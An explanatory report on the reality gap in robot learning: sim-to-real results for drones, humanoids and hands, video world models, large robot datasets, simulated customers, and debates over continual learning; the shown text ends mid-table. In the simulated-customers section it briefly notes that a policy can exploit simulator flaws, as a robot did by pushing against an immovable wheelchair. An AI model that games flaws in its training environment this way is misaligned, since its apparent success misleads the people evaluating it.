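The RMA paper describes the policy trained by randomisation alone as very conservative, much like the block that stops short on most tables. RMA did almost as well as a policy that was given the true conditions. Estimating exact values such as friction and weight did worse than randomisation alone, perhaps because different combinations can have the same effect on the robot. RMA's eight numbers only need to contain enough information for the policy to choose its response.

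### Fifty seconds of real flight

Drone racing shows how much a little real data can help. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that raced against three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift beat Alex Vanover in 5 of 9 races, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 of 9. Its fastest time was half a second better than the best human time.

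Kaufmann and colleagues first trained the policy in an ordinary simulation. The drone then flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its exact position. The recordings showed that the real drone accelerated differently from the simulated one and that its own estimates of its position drifted at high speed. The team added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy further. To correct the acceleration, the simulator averaged the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings.

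Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomise the drone's physics. In simulated tests with realistic errors in physics or sensing, policies trained without the real data could not finish a single lap, even when their training had included randomisation. They point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because only Swift had the real data. When they gave the other methods Swift's model of the sensing errors, all of them improved, but only Swift completed the whole track reliably.

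The correction was specific to one drone and one track. Swift also needed the track to look the same as in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail. It had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could carry on if the drone still flew.

### Humanoids and hands in 2026

Humanoid robots can now stand up and dance in the real world after training in simulation, but measured success rates are scarce. *AGILE* (2026) reports that five humanoid tasks transferred to real hardware, a judgement based on watching the robots rather than on precise measurement. Most early failures came from errors in modelling motors and contact, or from policies whose movements were too violent for real motors. Randomisation and penalties for aggressive movements dealt with both.

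Handling objects is harder for humanoids than these demonstrations suggest. In *RESET* (2026), a system refined robot programs in simulation and then ran them unchanged on four robots. The three fixed-base robots succeeded in 210 of 240 real trials, but the Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40, despite an 84 per cent success rate on the same tasks in simulation.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid that had to walk and then handle objects. A pretrained robot model completed 43.3 per cent of the tasks after fine-tuning on 100 simulated demonstrations, compared with 46.7 per cent after 100 real ones. When the starting position, table or objects changed, a version fine-tuned on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the version fine-tuned on 100 real ones. This shows the benefit of being able to make many simulated demonstrations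 easily. It does not show that a simulated demonstration is worth more than a real one, because the simulated set was eight times larger and covered more situations.

For robot hands, results depend heavily on the task. With *DexGrasp-Zero* (2026), three different hands picked up ten objects, including a wine glass and a toy dog, with success rates of 88, 86 and 72 per cent over 50 trials each. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a hand had to grasp one object and then do a second task. The real-world success rate ranged from 67 per cent for pushing another object to 27 per cent for picking up a second one, and most failures happened during the second task.

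Turning an object within the hand remains difficult. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), a LEAP robot hand, a model used in research, averaged only 0.9 to 2.0 consecutive correct turns of a cube, despite system identification and randomisation. OpenAI's hand averaged 18.8 in 2018. The gap doesn't mean the field has gone backwards, because OpenAI used a different hand and an elaborate tracking system, but it does suggest that success on one carefully tuned set-up carries over poorly to another.

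Adding real examples to simulated training data can make up for some of the simulator's faults. In *DEXTERA* (2026), this raised the average real-world success rate of three learning methods from 29.2 to 61.9 per cent on a set of handling tasks. The simulator still simulated object motion inaccurately, partly because the system had to guess the objects' physical properties from a single image.

### Why walking and flying transfer better

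A walking robot deals mainly with its own body, which its developers can measure, and with the ground. A foot that lands 2 cm off target usually does no harm, and the next step can correct the error. A drone touches nothing in normal flight, and 50 seconds of data were enough to correct the simulated physics for one drone on one track.

Each object a robot hand handles can differ in weight, shape and surface. Several fingers may touch the object at once, and each contact can stick or slip. A mistake may cause the hand to drop the object, ending the task. OpenAI's robot hand never turned a ball more than a few times. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not varied the properties that affect rolling in simulation, or because a ball's motion is more sensitive to details missing from the simulator, such as the screw holes in the hand.

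OpenAI's 2018 vision system misjudged the block's position by about 3 mm in simulated images and 9 mm in real ones, although part of the difference came from the difficulty of measuring the true position. The hand could still turn a block with a 9 mm error, but an error that large would be a serious problem with a small screw.

Soft objects add another difficulty, because a cloth or sponge changes shape wherever the fingers press, and a simulator that treats everything as rigid cannot reproduce this. Softness in the robot itself can help, though. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) describes a flexible robot that grasped objects in 76 per cent of real trials and operated a switch in 78 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for each task in simulation. With just over 20 real trials per task, the small advantage could be due to chance. But there was no large drop from simulation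 to reality, and the researchers think the robot's flexibility absorbed small errors.

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) argues that robot hands could benefit from the careful engineering that worked for legged robots. Its approach includes fast simulation of touch, measuring how much force each motor produces for a given current, and training with uncertain motor behaviour. This would address the lack of touch sensing in OpenAI's system, but hands would still have to handle a variety of objects.

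### Does success in simulation predict success in reality?

Simulated success rates can be close to the real ones or far above them:

| Robot and task | Simulation (%) | Real world (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-arm Franka, eight tasks (*RESET*) | 96 | 95 |
| xTrainer, eight tasks (*RESET*) | 97 | 91 |
| ARX LIFT2, eight tasks (*RESET*) | 80 | 76 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, four tasks (*RESET*) | 84 | 33 |
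| Flexible robot, grasping (*Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?*) | 73 | 76 |

A developer who uses a simulator to choose between policies may not need accurate success rates, as long as the better policy in simulation is also better in reality. Researchers measure this with a correlation coefficient:

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x*ᵢ is the simulated score of policy *i*, *y*ᵢ is its real score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. If three policies score 70, 80 and 90 per cent in simulation and 40, 50 and 60 in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every simulated score is 30 points too high.

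The results of *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a small robot arm, come fairly close to this pattern. Policies did 9 to 31 points better in simulation than on the real robot, but *SO-101 Bench* concludes that comparisons between policies still held. Because this gap varied by 22 points, a narrow lead in simulation could easily disappear on the real robot. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot bumped it.

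*SimRetract* (2026) shows the risk of choosing policies this way more clearly. It trained a robot in simulation to take over a retractor, a tool that holds a surgical opening apart, from a surgeon's hand. The best version grasped the retractor in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 90 per cent of real ones. Without a mask that picked out the instrument in the camera image, the success rate fell to 88 per cent in simulation and 22 per cent in reality. A developer who relied on the simulator might have dropped the mask because it seemed to make little difference.

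Another test replays recorded real actions in the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and real positions. For the sliding block, the final positions are 4.2 cm apart, so the squared error is about 18 cm². Replay can find errors in the simulator's physics without new robot trials, but it cannot show whether a policy would have detected an error and corrected it.

Comparing individual trials is more informative. *RESET* photographed the layout of objects before each real trial, recreated it in simulation and ran the same program there. The real and simulated outcomes agreed in 95 per cent of trials on xTrainer and 90 per cent on ARX LIFT2. The second figure is more impressive because xTrainer nearly always succeeded. At the success rates in the table, chance alone would produce about 89 per cent agreement on xTrainer and 66 per cent on ARX LIFT2.

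Simulation can also underestimate how well a policy will work in reality. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that policies that transferred well often had lower success rates in simulation than in reality, because the simulated tests covered a wide range of conditions. Several competing methods scored well on the same simulated tests but did not work reliably on the real robot.

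## Can learned simulators and large robot datasets replace hand-built simulation?

A hand-built simulator contains only the physics its developers put into it, so it gets a crumpled towel or a wet glass wrong unless someone has modelled them. Developers can avoid this work by training a network on video to predict the results of a robot's actions, then letting the robot practise on the predictions. Or they can skip most of the simulated practice and train the policy on a very large amount of real experience. Both approaches improved real robots' performance in 2026, but neither has made the physics engine unnecessary, and both still need real data for most new tasks.

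### Predicting video from actions

A video world model takes recent camera images and a series of robot actions, and generates the images the cameras would record next. To use it as a simulator, developers run it in a loop with the policy, as in other model-based RL. The policy uses the latest frames to choose its next few actions, and the world model generates the frames that follow. At the end, a person or another model judges from the video whether the robot completed the task.

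Developers usually start with a general video generator and fine-tune it on recordings of robots, which pair each frame with the robot's action. Many generators learn by removing noise. In the version that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *WoVR+*, training blends real video with random noise:

blend = (1 − τ) × real + τ × noise

The network learns to predict the noise minus the real value. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.5. The blend is 0.2 and the difference is −1.2, so subtracting half the difference from the blend gives 0.8 again. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and takes several smaller steps of this kind, guided by the earlier frames and the robot's actions. In practice, it works on a compressed version of the video instead of on pixels.

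A learned simulator can start from just a photograph of a kitchen, without anyone entering a friction coefficient or the shape of a cup. But it learns only what tends to happen next in the recordings it was trained on, so it can generate video that looks realistic and is physically wrong.

### Drift, contact and missing events

Errors build up because the model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier output. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested this on a robot that packs a phone into a box, a four-stage job that takes about 70 seconds. When their world model generated the whole job from the first image, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Its estimates were more accurate when each stage started from real images.

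In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) turned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 into a robot simulator. The simulator also struggled with contact, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. The simulated episodes lasted only 8 seconds.

A world model is also unreliable about events missing from its data. If every recording shows a robot holding a dry glass, the model has little basis for predicting that a wet one will slip. RL makes this worse because the policy tries unusual actions. In *WoVR+*, the squared prediction error in the main camera view was about 2.4 times as large for actions from an exploring policy as for ordinary demonstrations. When predictions are wrong, the policy can earn false rewards, the problem that Dreamer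 4 limited with a penalty.

### Robots trained in predicted video

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared a world model directly with a hand-built simulator. They took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained one copy by RL in the world model and another in the simulator. They then tested the original policy and both copies on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task.

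| Task | Demonstrations only (%) | RL in hand-built simulator (%) | RL in world model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close a drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though the hand-built simulator included copies of the test scenes and the world model's training data didn't include these tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulators because the rewards also differed. In the hand-built simulator, the starting policy completed most tasks so rarely that the researchers had to reward partial progress. In the world model, rewards were given only for complete success, as judged by GPT-4o from the generated videos.

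Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tested a single policy on six real tasks, some of which needed two arms. They gave it 100 demonstrations per task, then recorded 120 of its own attempts at each task to train the world model. After 50 rounds of RL with no further real-world practice, its average success rate rose from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent, and it improved on every task.

For the phone-packing job, results depended on where the imagined practice started:

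| Training | Completed the whole job (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30 |
| Imagined practice from the beginning, reward at the end | 50 |
| Imagined practice from the beginning, reward after each stage | 55 |
| Practice starting at each stage equally often | 75 |
| Practice starting at each stage as often as full attempts reach it | 20 |

Few full attempts reach the last stage, so the final method gave the robot little practice at it. The robot then failed that stage in 14 of 18 tries. Each method had only 20 real trials, so the difference between 55 and 75 per cent could be luck, though the rise from 30 to 75 per cent is unlikely to be.

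These results don't show that practice in a world model is as good as practice in the real world. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues compared the two, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. When attempts in the simulator were limited, success rates on two tasks were 69 and 79 per cent after direct RL, and 92 and 94 per cent after practice in a world model. With unlimited attempts, direct RL reached 95 and 99 per cent, so the world model's advantage was that it needed fewer attempts.

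### Ranking policies without a robot

Developers can also use a video world model to choose between policies. Choromanski and colleagues ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in their simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time in reality, but 20, 35 and 30 per cent in generated video. The simulator wrongly ranks B above C, and their real success rates differ by 10 points, so B and C each get a violation of 0.10. A gets zero, so the mean is 0.067. When the researchers changed the background, added toys or asked for an unfamiliar object, the simulator ranked these changes by difficulty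 with a violation of 0.06 and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would be the hardest.

Generated video also allows tests that would be dangerous with a real robot. In one test, a policy told to grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues recreated such scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

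*WoVR+* reports a correlation of 0.97 between imagined and real success, but it is based on only two policies on each of three tasks. A simulator could get a high correlation just by predicting which tasks are hard, so the ranking of eight policies is better evidence. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), hardware trials remain the gold standard.

### Genie 3 and the Waymo World Model

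Self-driving cars need practice with events that almost never happen. Even in roughly 200 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars have encountered very few tornadoes or elephants. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from many varied videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. According to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, Genie 3 also keeps track of how an object looked after it leaves the view, unlike earlier world models.

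Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses) along with camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written request, rearrange the traffic, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the car had not given way. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Long scenes are harder to keep stable, although Waymo says a more efficient version of the model helps.

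Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Rare events are especially hard to check because there are few real recordings to compare them with. This matters more for events where the physics must be right, such as a skid on ice. A simulated elephant can be useful even if it walks oddly, because the car mainly has to detect it and stop.

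### Training on real experience

The other approach is to train one large policy on real recordings of many tasks. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take images, a written instruction and the robot's current position and produce a series of movements. Google established this design in 2023 with RT-2, by training a model that already understood text and images to control a robot. According to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, RT-2 could move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in its robot data.

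The web has plenty of photographs but few recordings of robot movements, so companies have had to collect their own. The Gemini Robotics policies in the Veo experiment learned from demonstrations that people gave by remote control over 12 months. The company Generalist uses cheaper wearable devices that record people's hands as they work. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, and its *GEN-1* reported more than 500,000 by April 2026.

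Generalist says that more pretraining data reduces a policy's errors in a predictable way:

error = (*D*c / *D*)^α

*D* is the number of recorded action sequences, and *D*c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21 per cent. The error is the difference between predicted and recorded movements, but success on real robots also rose with more pretraining. The formula can't hold for unlimited data, because it predicts an error that approaches zero. Two people may fold the same shirt differently, so no amount of data would make their next movement fully predictable.

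Only large models kept benefiting from more data. A version with a billion weights stopped benefiting, much like the small models that did worse on Python after pretraining on text. Versions with six and seven billion weights kept improving.

On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), policies without pretraining succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average, compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 99 per cent for GEN-1. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. The rise from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence that pretraining helps, but GEN-1 also added RL and other changes, so the extra data may not explain the rise from 64 to 99 per cent. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks have not reached 99 per cent.

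All these figures come from Generalist, and the other main results also come only from the companies that produced them. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of first-person human video and claimed to have found the first true scaling law in robotics. Generalist had made a similar claim nine months earlier.

### New robots and new homes

GEN-1's pretraining data contained no robots, so its results depend on transfer from human hands to mechanical ones. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested this kind of transfer by having its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never entered. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version without pretraining on human behaviour. Figure kept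 the other training conditions the same, so the comparison is fairly informative. But the robots aren't yet dependable, since they failed 44 per cent of trials even though they had already practised these kinds of task elsewhere.

Skills can also transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a policy that folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that it succeeded with 80 per cent of T-shirts, about as well as experienced human operators controlling that robot for the first time. The policy's training data included other robots folding laundry, so it only had to adapt a known skill to new arms.

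An earlier model, π0.5, could clean kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. To find out why, Physical Intelligence trained versions without web data, without data from other homes or without data from other kinds of robot, and concluded that transfer from these sources was essential.

Even so, customers usually have to provide some data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune a model for each application. Fine-tuning takes much less work than training from scratch, but a robot that worked anywhere without preparation wouldn't need it.

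### Cost, coverage and error

A physics engine takes a lot of work to set up, but then it runs fast. OpenAI's 2018 robot hand got about 46 hours of simulated practice per machine for each hour of real time. The standard world model in *WoVR+* generates 9.4 frames a second, so if each frame covers a tenth of a second, it runs slightly slower than real time. Recording an hour of real data takes at least an hour of someone's time. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, Generalist's half a million hours of recordings would have cost $10 million before equipment and computing.

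| | Physics engine | Video world model | Large real dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Modelling objects and scenes | Recording data and generating every frame | People's time |
| Rare events | Anything developers can model | Events similar to those in its videos | Whatever happened during recording |
| Main errors | Wrong or missing physics | Drift, invented objects and false successes | Few examples of the policy's own mistakes |

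Teams combine these methods because each can supply what another lacks. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, for example, used demonstrations, recordings of the policy's own attempts and a world model. Demonstrations give a policy a reasonable start but rarely show how to recover from its particular mistakes. Recordings of its own attempts do show this, and a world model can turn a few hundred of those recordings into much more practice.

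Physics engines remain useful when a policy needs highly varied practice and the physics is fairly simple. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one walking policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, more than anyone could afford to build as physical robots. The policy then worked on real robots without further training.

### Simulated customers

Software agents have a reality gap too. Developers train and test them in mock offices and shops, often with a language model playing the customer. Human behavior is harder to simulate than email software, which developers can copy exactly.

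Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real people with simulated customers on τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps customers of an airline and a shop. They gave 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated customers, who all dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

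The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return", while a simulated customer would supply a name, an email address and an order number in the first message. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent for people, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent for people. Simulated customers also complained less when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test, one model's overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 when the researchers told it to behave more like the people in the study.

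The automatic grading was also unrealistic. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. People rated 71 per cent of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark, and some from customers who were satisfied with an answer that broke the company's rules.

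The participants were playing roles, mostly in American English, and real customers with their own money at stake could be less patient. The study also measured the gap only in testing, but an agent trained by RL with simulated customers could learn to rely on their habits, much as the AIREC robot learned to push against a wheelchair that could not move. It might never learn to ask for an order number, for example, because simulated customers always provide one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then checking the results with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

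## Must these obstacles be removed before AI can do most human work?

AI systems can do useful work despite these obstacles, such as writing software and answering customers' questions, but doing most human work is harder. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a system that can do the whole job, including the parts people learn only by doing it. The debate therefore centres on memory. Poor transfer and sample inefficiency add to the problem because they limit how much a system learns from each experience.

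### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) argues that AI cannot replace most office workers until it can learn as they do. He spent about 100 hours trying to make language models useful for producing his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but the models did not improve. In his view, workers are useful mainly because they build up context and improve with practice, and raw intelligence matters less.

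He compares the models to saxophone pupils. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. He imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one, who must play Charlie Parker's music from those instructions alone. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

The comparison works best for skills that people can't put into words. A written note can fully record a simple fact, such as a client's preference for phone calls. Language models also start with some skill, so they might be more like a professional clarinettist who reads a page of advice before picking up a saxophone. She would still need practice, but the page would help her far more than it would help a child.

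Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data on each white-collar task to automate them all within five years. This approach would replace learning on the job with training in advance. Patel replied that a system could do many of the tasks fairly well and still fail as an employee, because it would never come to understand the firm.

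In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two computer scientists argue more generally that learning can't end at release, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and a system has to keep updating its approximations. They call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units. That method has worked in small networks, but this doesn't show that it would cure forgetting in large language models.

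### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, argue that AI needs a different learning architecture. At present, engineers choose the data, design the rewards and decide the order of the training stages, so most of the decisions about learning happen outside the system. Their design would move these decisions inside it, using three parts:

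- **System A** learns from observation by predicting what it will see, hear or read, as language models do in pretraining. It cannot choose what data to get next, and it struggles to tell causes from correlations.
- **System B** learns from action, as in reinforcement learning (RL). It can discover new solutions but needs a great many attempts.
- **System M** is a controller. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, then decides which of the other two should learn, from what data, and when to replay memories.

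Suppose a household robot keeps mispredicting how a wet glass will move. System M could detect the errors and have System B try a few gentle grips. System M could then pass the results to System A and replay them while the robot was idle. System A's better predictions would reduce the number of grips System B had to try.

Systems A, B and M depend on one another, which makes it hard to get them started. Dupoux and colleagues propose two nested loops. In the inner loop, Systems A and B learn over a simulated lifetime while System M's rules stay fixed. The outer loop scores the whole lifetime and adjusts the starting design of all three systems, much as evolution does. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so it might need millions of lifetimes, each of which would involve learning from millions of examples. The simulated worlds would also have to be realistic and varied,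 and run faster than real time, so this remedy for poor learning would face the reality gap.

The paper doesn't test its proposal with an experiment. It makes a good case that animals have abilities current AI lacks, but it doesn't show that AI needs those abilities to do most jobs. It also claims that deployed models learn essentially nothing, which leaves out what they learn in context.

Researchers have built some of the necessary components. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, LeCun and others that adapts while it plans, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

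### Getting by with context and retraining

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining and RL give a model broad skills, while in-context learning provides a weaker and shorter version of learning on the job. He said these existing methods together "may just be enough" for AI that matches the best human experts, and would certainly be enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

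Amodei's main evidence came from programming. A new engineer might need six months to learn a large program, whereas a model can read the code into its context. He said users of Claude Code seldom complained that it lacked experience at their company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20 per cent less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity. Amodei has an interest in the answer, and the study tested older models.

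The dispute depends on how much of a job's know-how is or could be written down. Amodei suggested that, to learn a video editor's job, an AI system could study past edits, read viewers' comments and question the staff. It might learn much of what an editor picks up over months this way, but neither man cited a test of the idea.

A long enough context could in theory hold everything a worker experiences. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that if employees take six months to become productive, a developer could fit those six months into the context window. Reading 200 words a minute for 125 eight-hour days would cover 12 million words, or about 16 million tokens. In the 80-layer model used earlier as an example, the keys and values for that text would take up about 5,200 GB, 37 times as much as 70 billion weights. More efficient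 designs need less memory, but video would add a lot. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem that needs no new research.

The same essay explains why sample inefficiency may matter less than it seems. Training is a one-time cost that a company can spread over billions of sessions. If it costs $10 million to teach a model a skill that a million customers need, each customer's share is $10. But if the skill is one firm's unusual way of handling insurance claims, that firm has to cover the whole cost, and a person who learns it in a month is much cheaper.

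Frequent retraining is another substitute. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, described it in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay. In the scenario, companies fine-tune models weekly and later daily, using more and more data from real work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies just hadn't turned this into an easy-to-use product.

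Greenblatt thinks people also learn at work by something like RL, noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. He says AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but he sees these as differences of degree. He also thought that in most jobs, confusion and poor planning held AI back more than a lack of learning did. If he is right, better models could take over a lot of work before anyone solves continual learning.

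The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he argues that language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed near current levels without continual learning. That could be true without AI doing most human work.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas went further, predicting it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both remarks. Traders on a small play-money market were less confident. In October 2025 they gave a 39 per cent chance on *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, which required a major new idea that worked for general language models.

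"Satisfying" could mean many things. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a demanding standard in the Transformer article. A system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and learn the new information without overwriting the old.

Published work had not met that standard by the start of December 2026. In the experiment with 100 sets of questions, the best combination of methods for updating weights kept only about a third of the material. In May, Lampinen (2026) noted in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* a growing sense that this was one of the largest gaps between people and AI. In October, Google Research still described deployed language models as largely static.

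Models made more progress without weight changes. By October, leading models were getting better at an obscure board game with practice, which they had not done in July. Someone who counts notes and context as continual learning could call this a partial success, but ten playthroughs of one game involve far less learning than six months in a job.

Most recently, IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reported that the company Induction Labs trained a model on data the model had gathered itself, and that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. This bears on the first of Liu's requirements, but the result comes from only one benchmark, and the score doesn't show whether the model can keep learning after release.

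The public evidence therefore doesn't support Douglas's prediction, although a company could have a better method that it hasn't described. He also predicted that robotics would start working much sooner than people expected. Robots improved in 2026, but Figure's still failed 44 per cent of trials in unfamiliar homes.

### What happened to earlier barriers

Optimists often reply that experts have been wrong about such barriers before. Larger models trained on more data solved many language processing problems that researchers had considered fundamental. Readers can check this argument against Cremer's interviews from 2019 and early 2020, because the experts named specific limitations.

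| Limitation discussed in the interviews | Evidence from later models |
|---|---|
| Grammar | GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for reading and writing on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematical reasoning | GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 on the same scale |
| Long-term planning | With memory features, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person's action count on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
| Flexible memory | Models keep useful notes but often hold on to early mistakes |
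| Continual learning | Most models still have frozen weights after release |

Models have largely overcome the first two limitations and made great progress on planning, at least in short games, but the two limitations that concern memory remain. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed that flexible memory would come first and enable continual learning, so by their reasoning better note-keeping could be an early warning of further progress. They drew this map of dependencies themselves as an illustration and called it far from definitive.

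The fall of other barriers is weaker evidence that the remaining ones will fall soon than it seems, because the easy ones fall first. Suppose a list has 30 easy barriers, each with a 90 per cent chance of falling within five years, and 10 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. After five years, we would expect 27 easy barriers and one hard one to have fallen, or 70 per cent of the list. But nine of the remaining 12 would be hard, and the average barrier left would have only a 30 per cent chance of falling in the next five years.

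An obstacle's persistence is also weak evidence that it is hard to overcome. A problem can remain unsolved for years because few people with enough computing power have worked on it. Greenblatt suggested that companies had not tried more ambitious forms of continual learning because they could make easier gains elsewhere.

### Office work without robots

AI that can't control a robot can't do most of a nurse's job, but it could still do office work such as preparing tax returns. That work requires it to operate a computer reliably, and in February 2026 Amodei named reliable computer use as one of the obstacles to deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in a year and a quarter.

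The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives one reason why progress was slower here than in programming. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to work on, but can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Companies therefore build imitations of popular websites and office software, which takes a lot of labour.

### Could automated research remove the obstacles?

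AI may be able to solve these problems itself. The *AI 2027* co-author expects algorithms to improve faster once AI can write code better than the best programmers, and faster still once it can do all AI research. On this view, an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 could arrive in 2028. Greenblatt also expects AI research to be fully automated before AI can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

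AI research suits current systems fairly well, because the code and results are in writing and programs can check many of them. But speeding up one part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made AI development 15 to 20 per cent faster overall, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. He referred to Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

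Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the pace, so for a larger gain AI would also have to speed up choosing and running experiments.

Testing may be an especially slow step in research on continual learning. To find out whether a system can learn from six months of an editor's feedback, researchers need either six months of feedback or a simulated editor, which may not behave like a real one. Shorter tests can eliminate bad methods quickly, but they can't fully replace long ones.

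The plan could also be circular. If good research requires judgement that people develop only over years of practice, AI would need continual learning before it could invent continual learning, unless papers, code and experiment logs contain enough of that judgement.

### Forecasts

These forecasts are about different achievements, and none exactly matches the definition of AGI as AI that can do most intellectual work. Patel's second forecast comes closest.

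| Forecaster | Made in | What AI would be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Handle a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a good manager could in a week | 2028 |
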